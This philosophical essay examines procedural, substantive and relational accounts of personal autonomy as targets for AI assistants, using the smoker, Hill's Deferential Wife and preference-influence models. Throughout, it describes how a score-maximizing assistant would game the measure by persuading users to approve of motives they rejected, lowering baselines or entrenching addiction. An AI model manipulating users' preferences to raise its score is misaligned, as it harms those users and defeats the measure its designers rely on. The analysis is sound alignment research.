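# Procedural, Substantive and Relational Accounts of Autonomy as Goals for AI

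## What an account of autonomy is, and what it means to maximize one

Autonomy is self-government. The Greeks applied the word to city-states that made their own laws. It became common to apply it to people only during the Enlightenment, above all through Immanuel Kant, for whom a will is autonomous when it gives itself the moral law. Most philosophers now write about something looser, personal autonomy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* describes this as the ability to find one's real commitments by reflection and to live by them despite interference. Put simply, a person is autonomous when she acts on motives, reasons or values that are her own. Engineers also call machines autonomous when they run without supervision, but that is a different subject.

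It is hard to say which desires are a person's own, because parents, schools, hunger, advertisements and friends all shape what she wants. Most of this influence leaves her in charge of what she does, but some influences seem to take the decision away from her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), every account of autonomy tries to explain the difference. Philosophers agree about the clear cases, such as brainwashing and addiction, but have never agreed about what makes them clear.

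An account of autonomy states the conditions under which a motive counts as a person's own. Philosophers want such an account for several purposes, including deciding whom to hold responsible and whose choices to leave alone. People who build AI systems also need one if they want an assistant to make its users more self-governing, because they have to specify what it should increase. That quantity is the assistant's target. A person's score is the number the account would assign to her situation if it were used this way.

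### How accounts differ

Some accounts of autonomy apply to single choices and others to whole lives. Marina Oshana calls people autonomous only if they have real power over the choices that set the direction of their lives, so one well-considered decision does little to show that someone is autonomous. Diana Meyers applies the term to both, distinguishing episodic autonomy, the ability to decide in particular situations, from programmatic autonomy, the ability to decide large matters such as whether to be a mother or devote oneself to a career. A girl whose upbringing presents marriage as the only serious prospect may have plenty of episodic autonomy and little programmatic autonomy. The distinction matters for an AI assistant because it receives requests one at a time. It could help such a girl make many good choices within a life whose overall direction she never considered, and a score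 that added up single choices would keep rising.

Having the capacity for personal autonomy also differs from exercising it. On the usual view, almost everyone has the capacity, but fewer people live autonomously. Theorists disagree about whether a person must actually reflect on what she does (or approve of it, or weigh reasons about it), or whether it is enough that she would do so in suitable circumstances. If a designer scores capacity, the assistant will teach people. If the designer scores exercise, the assistant will repeatedly prompt people to reflect, because each act of reflection adds to the score. If the score depends on what a person *would* think, she doesn't have to reflect at all, and the assistant's estimate of her answer replaces her own.

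Kant's autonomy belongs to every rational being and does not come in degrees, whereas personal autonomy does. Marilyn Friedman combines the two ideas by setting a threshold for autonomy and allowing degrees above it. On her account, a woman who chooses a subservient role out of her deepest commitments passes the threshold, so her choice is autonomous, but she is less autonomous than a woman who rejects the norms that devalue autonomy. A threshold gives an optimizer a point at which to stop, while on a pure scale of degrees there is always more autonomy to produce, even in someone who may be quite content with what she has.

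The main division in the literature is between procedural and substantive accounts. On a procedural account, autonomy depends on how a person relates to her motives or arrives at them, typically through critical reflection. Philosophers call such accounts content-neutral because they place no limit on what an autonomous person may want. Substantive accounts build in values. Strong versions rule out certain choices as autonomous, so that nobody can autonomously prefer slavery or subservience. Weak versions leave the choices open but require certain attitudes toward oneself, such as self-respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains that many feminist philosophers have preferred content-neutrality because it allows a life of care and dependence to be as autonomous as a life of self-reliance, and because it distinguishes ruling oneself from ruling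 oneself correctly. Their critics reply that a person can absorb an oppressive norm so thoroughly that her reflection only confirms it.

An account of autonomy can treat relations with other people as causes of autonomy or as part of it. On a causal account, parents, teachers and friends help a person to develop autonomy, or stunt it, but autonomy itself is a feature of the person. On a constitutive account, a person who lacks certain relations or outside conditions is not autonomous, however strong her mind. The difference matters for an optimizer. If friends matter only because they produce a capacity for reflection, a machine that produces the same capacity more quickly can replace them without lowering the score, but the score would fall if friendship were itself part of autonomy.

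### Four families and a minimal view

Hierarchical accounts of autonomy, which go back to Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin in the 1970s, start from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also wish that she didn't want it. Her wish is a second-order desire, and on these accounts she governs herself when she approves, at that higher level, of the motive she acts on.

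On a reasons-responsive account, a person governs herself only if her motives, or the mental processes behind them, respond to a sufficiently wide range of reasons for and against what she is doing. Her approval of her motives is not enough, because someone who cannot see what she has reason to do, or cannot be moved by it, is not able to authorize her own actions.

Substantive accounts add the values already described, as limits on what she may choose or as attitudes that she must have toward herself.

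Relational accounts also consider a person's relationships with other people. Constitutive relational accounts make her autonomy score depend on facts outside her head, such as who has power over her or which courses of action are open to her. Together, those courses of action are her option set.

The families overlap, and many philosophers combine them in a single theory. Veltman and Piper (2014), in *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender*, cover much the same ground by asking what each account requires: a process of self-reflection; competencies, values or attitudes toward oneself; or control over one's circumstances. The discussion of targets leaves out incompatibilism, the view that nobody governs herself if causes beyond her control determine her motives. An assistant could not change whether such causes determine people's motives, so on this view nothing it did would raise anyone's score.

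Other accounts require much less for autonomy than any of these. Sarah Buss explains self-government by the difference between a healthy human being and one with an affliction such as intense pain, fear, anxiety, fatigue, depression or obsession. On her view, an affliction deprives a person of autonomy only if it is bad enough to distort her reasoning. Uma Narayan would treat a choice as autonomous if the person was a "normal adult", without serious cognitive or emotional impairment, and not under "literal outright coercion by others". Her examples include the Sufi Pirzadi women of India, who live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They know that the practice limits their education and movement and makes them dependent on men, but they also value the propriety it signifies and the standing it gives them among other Muslim women. Narayan objects to treating such women as dupes and wants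 to limit the state's licence to interfere with their choices.

Narayan's minimal view has much to recommend it as a test of when other people must stand back, though critics complain that it overlooks the subtler effects of oppressive norms, which seldom make anyone ill or amount to coercion. It was not meant to be maximized, and as a target it has a different weakness. Most adults would already have the full score, so the assistant could raise it only for people who are in pain, depressed or under threat. For everyone else, flattery, nagging and salesmanship would leave the score unchanged unless they made someone ill or involved a threat.

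### From an account to a target

Much the same is true of the richer accounts, though less obviously. They are meant to sort cases, and turning a sorting rule into a quantity to increase requires four further decisions.

Endorsement might mean what a person says when asked, how she behaves, or a prediction of what she would say after a week's thought. These can differ, so it matters which one the assistant measures.

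The time of measurement matters as much. The smoker may approve of her cigarette as she lights it, regret it by evening, and at seventy be glad or sorry about the whole habit. Scoring approval at the moment of action rewards an assistant for making people comfortable with what they are doing. If approval is scored years later instead, the assistant has to consider the approval of a future self whom its own advice will help shape.

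Accounts of autonomy also differ in whose judgment they rely on. A person can judge her own situation, an observer can judge it, or a theorist can judge it by a standard she rejects. Endorsement accounts rely on her own view. Strong substantive accounts cannot, because they hold that her view may be part of what undermines her autonomy.

The last element is the baseline, the situation against which the assistant's effect counts as a gain or a loss. Let s(a) be a person's score after the assistant takes action a, and let b be the baseline score, so that the gain is s(a) − b. If b is a fixed number, it does not affect which action is best, because the action with the highest s(a) also has the highest s(a) − b. The baseline does matter when a designer lets the assistant act only where the gain is positive, since b then determines which actions are allowed. It matters even more when the assistant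 can change b. Suppose a company records each user's autonomy at the end of her first week and rewards improvement after that. If the assistant discourages her during that week, it lowers b and makes every later gain look larger.

Once these four decisions are made, the assistant has a number to raise, and an optimizer raises a number in whatever way takes the least effort. Suppose, in the smoker's case, that the assistant scores the match between what she wants and what she approves of wanting. It can help her stop wanting cigarettes, which takes months and often fails. It can also persuade her that smoking is one of life's pleasures and that her scruples are fussy, which might take an evening. Both produce a match and the score doesn't distinguish between them, so an optimizer would favor persuasion because it is much easier.

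The example depends on an omission in strict endorsement accounts. On these accounts, neither the history of a person's higher-order attitudes nor their truth bears on whether she governs herself now. This is defensible as a thesis about what self-government is, and someone who holds it can still value history and truth and object to other people tampering with them. But an optimizer that maximizes a score based on the account is free to change anything the score omits if doing so raises the score. The same is true of every account used as a target, even if its omissions are harmless in a definition, because every definition leaves most of the world out.

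A designer could also give the assistant rules, so that it raises the score but never lies, threatens or hypnotizes. Even a short list of such rules would block many of the worst ways to raise the score. But to write the list, the designer must decide which influences on a person's motives are illegitimate, and accounts of autonomy are meant to answer that question. An assistant could talk the smoker into being comfortable with smoking without lying or threatening. To forbid this, the designer needs a reason why such persuasion is worse than help with quitting, and the original account doesn't supply one.

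### The Deferential Wife

The submissive housewife, the case that has most divided philosophers of autonomy, comes from an essay on a different subject. *Servility and self-respect* (Hill, 1991; first published in 1973) asks whether servility can be as much a vice as arrogance, and whether people have duties to themselves. Hill writes that there seems to be something morally wrong with the housewife, yet if she sacrifices only her own interests, nobody else seems to have a right to complain.

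Hill's Deferential Wife dresses to her husband's taste, entertains the people he chooses, and has sex when he wants to. If a better job for him means living somewhere else, she goes without complaint, and gives almost no weight to the friends she will leave or to where she would rather live. She loves him and is happy, but love alone does not explain her conduct, and she does not serve him as a means to happiness. Nor does she give way on some matters in exchange for his giving way on others. She tends not to form interests, values or ideals of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. Nobody has to push her into this, and she is "quite glad, and proud, to serve her husband as she does".

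Hill's verdict, as *The Rationality of Valuing Oneself* (Stark, 1997) reports it, is that she fails to value her moral rights properly and so violates a duty to herself. In *Self-respect reconsidered*, Hill (2012) looks back on the essay and traces such a failure to either of two sources. A person may not know that she is the equal of others, or she may know it and care about it less than she should.

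Philosophers of autonomy adopted the case because many people feel that the woman does not govern herself, but the feeling is hard to justify. She is a healthy adult and nobody coerces her, so on the minimal view she is fully autonomous. Andrea Westlund points out that she also seems unambivalent, and that Frankfurt's account counts such wholehearted deference as self-government. But Susan Babbitt argues that habitual servility defines the woman's sense of herself, and that the concept of autonomy does not apply to such a self.

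Garnett's *Ghost-Written Lives* gives the clearest explanation of why the dispute persists. To isolate the puzzle, Garnett assumes, while admitting that it is unrealistic, that a deferential wife fears neither violence nor a ruinous divorce, and that she would choose deference even if she had good alternatives. If autonomy means rule by a person's real self, she may be autonomous, because people can come to identify with almost anything and her deference may express her real self. If instead she lacks autonomy because her values are false, we need an explanation of why governing oneself by false values is not self-government, since a country can govern itself badly and still be self-governing.

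Garnett's own solution is to separate the choice of a life from the life chosen. A woman who has always dreamt of military service enlists freely and must then follow orders she cannot refuse. Her enlistment was autonomous, but it committed her to a less autonomous life. In the same way, the Deferential Wife may freely choose to put herself under another person's rule. This differs from the earlier contrast between single choices and whole lives, because even one evening's deference can be both freely chosen and a submission to someone else's rule. Garnett also notes that Hill's description conflates two dispositions: caring for her husband's good above her own, and doing whatever he wants. Parents care for their children in the first way without losing any autonomy, whereas the second, he argues, is a form of obedience.

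### A job offer and an assistant

Suppose a firm in another city offers the Deferential Wife a job. Her husband would rather stay where they are. She has thought about her deference and approves of it, and she asks an AI assistant to help her decline the offer politely and then run the household as her husband likes it. She is following what he likes, whether or not it is good for him, so this is deference in Garnett's narrower sense.

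The case leaves out where her outlook came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* (2009) describes her as living in a world where women routinely lack schooling and access to the best jobs, depend on men for money, and are therefore more likely to want to serve them. That can be true of her past even if she would now choose the same life with every option available to her. The assistant has no easy way to find out, and it could do at least five things.

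- It could do as she asks. It writes a gracious refusal to the firm, then plans the meals, the guest lists and her wardrobe to her husband's taste.
- It could prompt her to reflect. Before the letter goes out it asks how she came to think that his preferences count for more than hers, whether she is content to have learned it in that way, and whether she would want a daughter to think the same. Then it does what she decides.
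- It could supply facts and practice in reasoning: the salary, the cost of two households or of a move, what the work would consist of, what tends to happen to people who return to paid work later rather than now. It could also set out the case for each answer and let her find the weak points, so that she is better at such decisions afterwards.
- It could decline the self-effacing tasks. It tells her that it will help with her accounts, her travel and her correspondence in general, but will write no letter that gives up the job solely because he would like her to, and will not arrange her days around his wishes alone.
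- It could leave her opinions alone and improve her legal, financial and social position. It helps her to open a bank account in her own name, explains what the law would give her if the marriage ended, puts her back in touch with the friends she left behind in the last move, and asks the firm whether it would hold the post for six months.

Each of these courses has some merit, and a sensible friend might take several of them in the same week. An assistant built to raise one score would have to rank them, and which came first would depend on the account of autonomy behind the score. Even the plainest of the five accounts depends on a baseline. Writing the refusal for her changes almost nothing compared with what she would have done without an assistant, since she would have written it herself, but it leaves her with one option fewer than she had on the morning the offer arrived.

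## Endorsement: approving the motives one acts on

The refusal letter takes an option away from the Deferential Wife. On accounts that follow Harry Frankfurt, this does not affect her autonomy, which depends only on her attitude toward the motives she acts on.

### Frankfurt's hierarchy

Frankfurt's 1971 article, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", starts from first-order desires, which are desires to do something, like smoking or going home. A person usually has several that conflict, and Frankfurt calls the one that moves her to act her will. Second-order desires are desires about one's own desires, and a person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, recounts Frankfurt's example of a man who is curious about addiction and would like to feel a craving for heroin, though he may not want the craving to make him take any. Frankfurt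 cares more about second-order volitions, which are desires for a particular desire to be the one that moves you. He calls a creature without any second-order volitions a wanton. Dogs and small children are wantons, and so is an adult who doesn't care which of her desires moves her. In a later lecture, Frankfurt (2005) traces this structure to people's ability to step back from what is going on in their minds, observe it, and approve of it or wish it were different, an ability he thinks is probably unique to humans.

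Frankfurt's best-known examples are two drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to abstain. His second-order volition is to act on the desire to abstain, but he takes the drug anyway. Whittingham, in *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*, explains that the man does something he wants to do, but his motive is not truly his own because he has identified with the desire to abstain. The willing addict has the same craving and is glad of it. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, he would do whatever it took to get the craving back if it faded.

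As Scanlon explains, Frankfurt holds that the willing addict takes the drug freely and is responsible for taking it. But the addict lacks free will, since he would crave the drug whatever he thought of it, and it is only a coincidence that he approves. *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* (*Mind*, 2017) defends Frankfurt on responsibility, on the grounds that neither addict controls what he does, but only the willing one expresses himself in doing it.

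A designer could therefore score whether a person approves of the motive she acts on, or whether that motive would give way if she stopped approving of it. An assistant that maximized the second score would coach people in breaking habits, but it would also rate a mother who could reason herself out of loving her child above one who couldn't. Frankfurt came to believe nearly the opposite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he regards what a person cannot bring herself to will as the best indication of where she stands. Most accounts of autonomy that grew out of his article test only for approval, and by that test the willing addict governs himself.

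### Values, plans and cares

Other philosophers also held that a person governs herself when her motives agree with her own standpoint, but they gave different accounts of what that standpoint is. For Watson, it consists of the person's values. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath while seeing nothing to be said for doing it. Someone who learned early that divorce is always wrong may recoil from it long after she has stopped seeing any reason to stay married. Both want something that they do not value. Watson defines a person's values as the ends and principles that she would say make up a good and defensible life, when she is calm and not deceiving herself. She acts freely to the extent that these values, together with her factual beliefs, determine what she does.

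Watson observes that a desire can influence a person's judgment for as long as it lasts. This is a reason to assess her approval of her motives in a cool moment rather than while she is acting.

Michael Bratman holds that a person's actions must also fit her longer-term plans, which connect her present self with her earlier and later ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that she can govern herself even while abandoning a plan. As a target for an AI assistant, agreement with plans is biased against change. The assistant could raise its score by talking people out of changing course, or by getting them to make plans so modest that they could hardly fail to keep them.

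Other accounts rely on what a person cares about. Agnieszka Jaworska describes caring as a structure that organizes many separate emotions, and Frankfurt's later work gives love a similar role. He imagines a mother who concludes that she has overriding reason to give up her child for adoption, then finds that she can't do it and may even be glad. By Watson's standard her motives have defeated her judgment, but by Frankfurt's later one she has learned what she cares about. A designer has to choose between these accounts to decide whether an AI assistant should help her go through with the adoption.

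### Ten motives

The simplest score is the share of a person's effective motives, the ones she actually acts on, that she endorses:

E = (effective motives she endorses) / (all her effective motives).

Suppose a woman acts on ten motives in a month and endorses six, so E is 0.6. The four she disapproves of make her smoke, check her phone in bed, make snide remarks to a colleague she envies, and lie down for an hour on Sunday afternoons, which her parents taught her to see as lazy.

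An assistant can bring her to nine out of ten by changing three motives. It helps her give up smoking, leave the phone in the kitchen and treat the colleague decently, so in those moments she now acts on motives she approves of. It can also bring her to nine by changing what she approves of, remarking that plenty of people smoke, that everyone looks at a phone in bed, and that the colleague had it coming. E is 0.9 either way. *It's Easy Being Free*, a set of notes on theories like Frankfurt's, makes the same point about freedom of the will. Someone whose first-order and second-order volitions conflict could go through therapy until the first agree with the second, or simply revise the second.

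Either kind of change adds 0.1 to E, so the assistant would choose the easier one, as it did with smoking alone. Cravings, fears and old habits are the hardest motives to change. They are also the ones people most want help changing, so such an assistant would be least inclined to give the help people most want.

The Sunday rest example shows that a rule against changing anyone's approval would not solve the problem. Watson notes that a person can be as estranged from the attitudes she was raised with as from her appetites. If her only objection to resting is that her parents would have disliked it, a good friend would tell her to rest. So either the motive or the disapproval may be what should change, and E is the same in both cases.

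Because E is a ratio, the assistant can also raise it by changing which motives she acts on. Adding thirty new motives to her month that are too trivial to object to, such as wanting to try a different tea, raises E to 36/40, or 0.9. Or the assistant can arrange her life so that the four rejected motives never come into play, which raises E to 6/6 but makes her life narrower. There is also no natural way to count motives. The Deferential Wife's wish to please her husband might be one motive or a separate one for every dinner, and the choice determines how much it affects E.

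### What gives the higher desire its authority?

Watson objects that Frankfurt's second-order desires are only more desires. Adding one to a conflict adds another competing desire without showing why that desire should prevail. A person might be indifferent to which of her second-order desires prevails, much as the wanton is indifferent among first-order ones. Appealing to a third-order desire to settle the matter raises the same question about that desire, and so on without end.

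Frankfurt anticipated the regress objection. In 1971 he answered that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, her commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson thought this arbitrary, since it amounts to refusing to consider higher-order desires beyond a certain point. Frankfurt later accepted part of the criticism, and Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, quotes him calling the earlier idea "terribly obscure". He then compared identification to checking arithmetic, an argument summarized in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes. Someone who keeps checking a sum can stop once she decides that more checking isn't warranted, even if she hasn't concluded that no error remains. Later still he appealed to satisfaction, meaning that a person feels no restlessness or resistance when the motive moves her. Peeters grants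 that decision and satisfaction end the regress, but doubts that either is enough to explain what makes someone a person.

Watson's own solution drops the hierarchy of desires and appeals to a person's values instead. People facing a choice usually ask what is worth doing, and only rarely which of their desires they want to act on. A person also can't disown all her values at once, because she would need other values to judge them by. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people seem able to distance themselves even from their considered judgments. Perhaps the only attitude nobody can disown is the desire to govern oneself. But if that desire lies behind everything a person does, it can't distinguish her self-governed actions from the others.

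For a designer, the replies to the regress are rules about when an assistant may stop asking whether a user endorses her motives. If endorsement is complete once she decides to stop checking, the assistant gains whenever she stops, and it has no reason to raise a doubt she hasn't thought of. If endorsement is complete once she is satisfied, the assistant gains by removing her restlessness, which reassurance does faster than a solution would. A woman halfway through rethinking her career is restless, so she would score lower than she did before she began. Adding further orders of approval would not help either, because the assistant can influence a third-order desire by the same means as a second-order one.

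### The hypnotist

MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on Frankfurt say that a person who acts on a desire that a hypnotist implanted does not have free will. But a hypnotist could also implant approval of the desire and a readiness to defend that approval with good arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a similar case in which someone manipulates a person's brain so that all her endorsements are highly responsive to reasons. She endorses everything she does, but many readers feel that the manipulator is governing her.

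Strict defenders of endorsement accounts hold that the origins of a person's motives don't matter to her autonomy. They reply that nobody chooses the attitudes she starts with, and that the hypnotist's subject just has a more unusual past than most people.

Another reply adds a condition on origins. In his early work, Gerald Dworkin held that a person is not autonomous if others have influenced his identification with his motives so decisively that "we are not prepared to think of it as his own choice". This rules out identification produced by hypnosis, but it relies on the idea of a person's own choice, which the account was supposed to explain. John Christman instead asks whether a person would reject a desire if she reflected on how she came to have it.

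Hypnotists this thorough hardly exist, and counting their victims as self-governing doesn't imply that there should be more of them. But an assistant that maximizes E would have a reason to produce more. The hypnotist's subject scores ten out of ten, so the assistant would rank her condition above the result of any honest help that ended at nine. Even without hypnosis, every conversation that leaves a person slightly more comfortable with a motive she had rejected raises E and moves her closer to that condition.

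It would also favor lasting motives when choosing which ones to make her approve of, because the gain ends when the motive does. Addiction would suit an optimizer well, since it persists whether or not she wants it. Once she approves of the addiction, the score stays high with no further work, and if the craving faded, she would try to get it back, like the addict in the Texas A&M account.

### Whose approval, and when

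*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models AI systems that can change the preferences by which people judge them. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step, which consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The paper adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. Because the same step can be good by one reward function and bad by another, the modeller must also choose which θ to use in evaluating each step.

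In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob rates this at −100. Once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates seeing more of them at +100. If each step is valued at Bob's rating at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and over any horizon longer than two steps the best policy is always to influence him.

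Carroll and colleagues argued that the training methods of the day had each made this choice without stating it.

| Preferences that judge the outcome | Method it resembled | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has at each moment | Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time | Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist |
| Those she has at the end | Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare finished answers | Flattery, or any other influence that leaves her satisfied |
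| Those she had at the start | Learning a model of her preferences, then optimizing it | Later changes of mind count for nothing |
| Those of the next step only | Recommenders that look one step ahead | Clickbait, which pleases now and erodes trust later |

The example in the second row is similar to the smoker's. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for junk food. A system that maximizes her final satisfaction learns that easing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made the request.

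Judging everything by a person's first preferences is still risky. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that acts on that ambition pushes him into the life and keeps him there, even though he dislikes it by then. The formal structure of a case also doesn't show which changes are welcome. They found that the mathematics of Bob's case can also describe a different situation, in which the influence seems desirable.

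They also proposed a more cautious test, under which a policy is unambiguously desirable if its expected total reward is at least as high as that of doing nothing, according to every reward function the person could come to have. But doing nothing always passes this test, and in Bob's case it is the only policy that does. If a smoker asks for help with quitting, the test would tend to forbid that help, because the smoker could probably enter a state of mind in which it seems like a loss.

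Frankfurt's hierarchy seems well suited to this difficulty, since the smoker's second-order volition identifies which of her possible selves she wants to be. The 2024 model cannot represent this volition directly. Its reward functions evaluate actions and states, so a person can express a preference about changes in her preferences only indirectly. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest that reward functions that also evaluate such changes might better capture personal autonomy.

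### Conflict between layers, and approval at the end

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take a step in that direction. They divide a person's preferences into short-term wants, goals that serve as means, commitments that belong to her identity, and abstract values. The identity layer includes Frankfurt's higher-order preferences. Their system maximizes an estimate of her well-being, with endorsement limiting how it may do so. The paper is a workshop sketch without experiments and leaves open the choice of layers, distance measures and tolerances.

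One limit concerns conflict between the layers. Let D(θ_t, s_t) be the disagreement at time t about what to do in situation s_t. The cumulative measure is

J_coh = Σ γ^t D(θ_t, s_t),

where γ is at most 1 and can discount distant conflict, and J_coh must stay below a set tolerance. For D the authors suggest, among other options, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is symmetric, so it doesn't register which layer moved toward the other. In their own example, someone works to support a family until the work itself undermines family life, and they hope that she will revise the work. Caring less about the family would reduce J_coh just as well.

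Adding up conflict over time also penalizes slow change. Suppose γ is 1 and a smoker's conflict starts at 0.4 a week. If she quits gradually and the conflict falls by 0.04 a week, the ten-week total is 2.2. If the assistant instead persuades her by the second week that smoking suits her, the total is 0.4. Under a tight tolerance, only the persuasion is admissible.

Another limit, reflective endorsement, applies to the whole course of events τ. J_refl = D_refl(τ; θ_T) measures how dissatisfied the user is with τ when she looks back from her final preferences θ_T. It is high if she would then prefer some readily available revision of what happened. This allows efforts that she resents at the time and is later glad of. But the system partly shapes θ_T, so it can satisfy the limit by making her someone who approves, as Alice's assistant did. It can also do so by leaving few revisions readily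 available. A user's thumbs-up at the end of a chat is a crude version of the same test.

Kanwal and Tran are alert to manipulation, and for this reason they also limit influence. They compare her expected preferences under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]).

The size of Δ is limited both at each step and in total over time. This prevents an assistant from remaking her final preferences at will, because every shift counts toward the total. A separate rule forbids the system from increasing her factual errors, which rules out some of the easier methods of persuasion.

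The influence limit is the most useful part of the proposal, but it is crude. Giving up smoking and becoming reconciled to it may be changes of similar size, so a limit that permits one will usually permit the other, and the assistant still has its original reason to prefer whichever is easier to bring about. The formula also misses some influence because it compares averages. If θ is a number and a policy raises or lowers it by 1 with equal probability, the average stays the same and Δ is zero, even though the policy changes the person's θ every time.

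Much then depends on the baseline. For education, the paper suggests comparison with a human tutor, while elsewhere the baseline may be close to no intervention. It concedes that a no-intervention baseline is suitable for limiting manipulation but inadequate where a person's existing path contains structural harm, such as discrimination, addiction or violence. In such cases, intervention may be necessary to preserve the person's agency. Measures of coherence and approval can't identify these cases, because doing so requires judging which preferences harm has shaped.

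### The letter to the firm

The Deferential Wife endorses the motive behind her request, and nothing in her resists it. If asked in a cool moment what makes a good life, she would describe something like her own, so she passes Watson's test. The motive also fits her plans, which are the household's, and what she cares about most, which is her husband. She is therefore at or near the maximum on every version of the score before the assistant does anything.

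The assistant should therefore do as she asks. Her approval is already complete, so asking where she learned to rank his preferences above her own could not raise the score and might lower it. Teaching her how to weigh the offer carries the same risk. Refusing the self-effacing tasks would obstruct a motive she endorses. A bank account and old friends would not raise the score, and the friends might lead her to question her motives. The influence limit also supports doing as she asks if the baseline is her life without an assistant, because she would have written the letter herself.

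Now suppose that the evening before, on an impulse she now regrets, she wrote to the firm to ask about the salary. She has then acted on a motive she disapproves of. The assistant could raise her score by telling her that curiosity about a job is nothing to be ashamed of, or by helping her lose interest in the job. It would pick whichever took less effort. Since she is so used to giving up her own interests, it would probably help her lose interest.

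## Reflection on how one came to want something

An assistant that maximized endorsement would avoid asking the Deferential Wife where she learned to put her husband first, but many philosophers think this question matters most. Weimer (2014) reports in *Autonomy and History* that theorists commonly count a desire as autonomous only if it has the right sort of history, usually one that began in the right way.

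Every desire has causes outside the person, so a historical account has to separate acceptable origins from unacceptable ones. On most such accounts, a desire is a person's own if she would still accept it after looking at where it came from.

### Christman's two tests

The best-known account of this kind comes from John Christman. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman (1991) grants that nobody is self-made and asks when a person's values are nevertheless her own. His answer, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, has three conditions. The person did not resist the development of a desire while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Her lack of resistance is not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Her reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

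Christman requires only minimal rationality. A person's beliefs must not openly contradict one another, and her preferences must be transitive, so that if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she also prefers tea to water. She doesn't have to investigate her past, which few people do, as long as she would not have resisted the way she came to have the desire if she had examined it. Someone who was hypnotized into a desire is not autonomous with respect to it if she would have objected to the hypnosis, even if she now acts on the desire happily.

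In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman shifted attention from the process to its result. *Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) gives Christman's later conditions in full. The person must be able to act on the value and reflect critically on it. If she did reflect on it at length, in varied circumstances and with an adequate account of how she came by it, she would not be alienated from it, and no "reflection-distorting factors" would constrain her thinking. A person is alienated from a value when she feels and judges that it has no place in an acceptable story of her own life.

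The two tests can give different results. Suppose a mother makes her daughter practise the piano, and the girl fights it for years. At thirty she plays every evening and would hate to stop. Her desire to play fails the 1991 test because she resisted its development, but it passes the 2009 test because she isn't alienated from it. The 2009 result seems better.

Christman's formal definition of alienation requires both a feeling and a judgment, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes him as saying that either one is enough. A man may judge that his strict upbringing did him no harm and still feel sick when he remembers how his father taught him never to cry. His emotional reserve is his own under the definition but not under the summary.

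Quante sees a larger problem in the many attitudes between loving a trait and being unable to live with it. If only severe alienation counts against autonomy, the kind that leaves someone without any settled sense of herself, almost everybody passes the test. If mild unease also counts, the test becomes about as demanding as requiring wholehearted approval, which Christman wanted to avoid. Quante also doubts that disliking one's own trait shows a lack of autonomy, since a woman who examines her temper and dislikes it is exercising her autonomy. He thinks autonomy depends on her ability to evaluate herself, whatever she concludes.

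### Twins, a violent marriage and a set of skills

Alfred Mele agrees that history matters, but he doesn't think autonomy depends only on how the person would react to that history. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he compares two women whose minds are now alike. One developed her devotion to work over many years, while brainwashers gave the other the same devotion overnight. An account based only on their present attitudes would imply that they are equally autonomous, and Mele thinks they are not.

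On his account, a person lacks autonomy with respect to an attitude if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her ability to control what she thinks and values, and she now cannot shed it. He makes an exception for people who arrange the bypassing themselves, for instance by paying someone to condition them out of a habit. A self-governing person must also deliberate reliably and have beliefs that allow her to deliberate in an informed way.

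Marilyn Friedman's account of autonomy centers on reflection. Someone who reflects on a want may endorse it wholeheartedly, reject it, or end up half-committed to it, and she is autonomous when she acts on wants she has endorsed. The reflection need not be conscious, and it can involve emotion and imagination. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, adds that for Friedman manipulation and deception can spoil this reflection.

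Friedman's hardest example is a woman who stays with a violent husband because of her religious beliefs about marriage. If those beliefs are what she "really cares about", her decision is autonomous, although Friedman warns that reflection under such conditions is less likely to show what a person cares about. The woman may see that staying will reduce her autonomy later and still care more about her marriage.

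She passes Friedman's threshold for autonomy, but Friedman ranks her as less autonomous than a woman who rejects the norms that devalue autonomy. A designer who aimed only for the threshold would have the assistant leave her alone. One who aimed to maximize autonomy would have it press her to give up those norms, however well she had reflected on them. So although Friedman's threshold is content-neutral, her ranking above it depends on what a person values.

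Diana Meyers describes autonomy as a competency made up of skills for discovering, defining and directing oneself. On her account, the authentic self keeps emerging as a person uses these skills, so there is no finished self to find. Meyers thinks upbringing can damage the skills unevenly. Western girls learn an emotional receptiveness that helps them discover what they feel but hinders them in defining and directing themselves, and the opposite is likely for boys. An AI assistant that aimed to develop these skills would mostly teach people how to use them.

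### The chance that a desire survives examination

Christman's and Friedman's accounts suggest a score. Let H(d) be the chance that a person would still accept desire d after examining its origin with undistorted reflection:

H(d) = P(she accepts d | she examines how d arose, undistorted).

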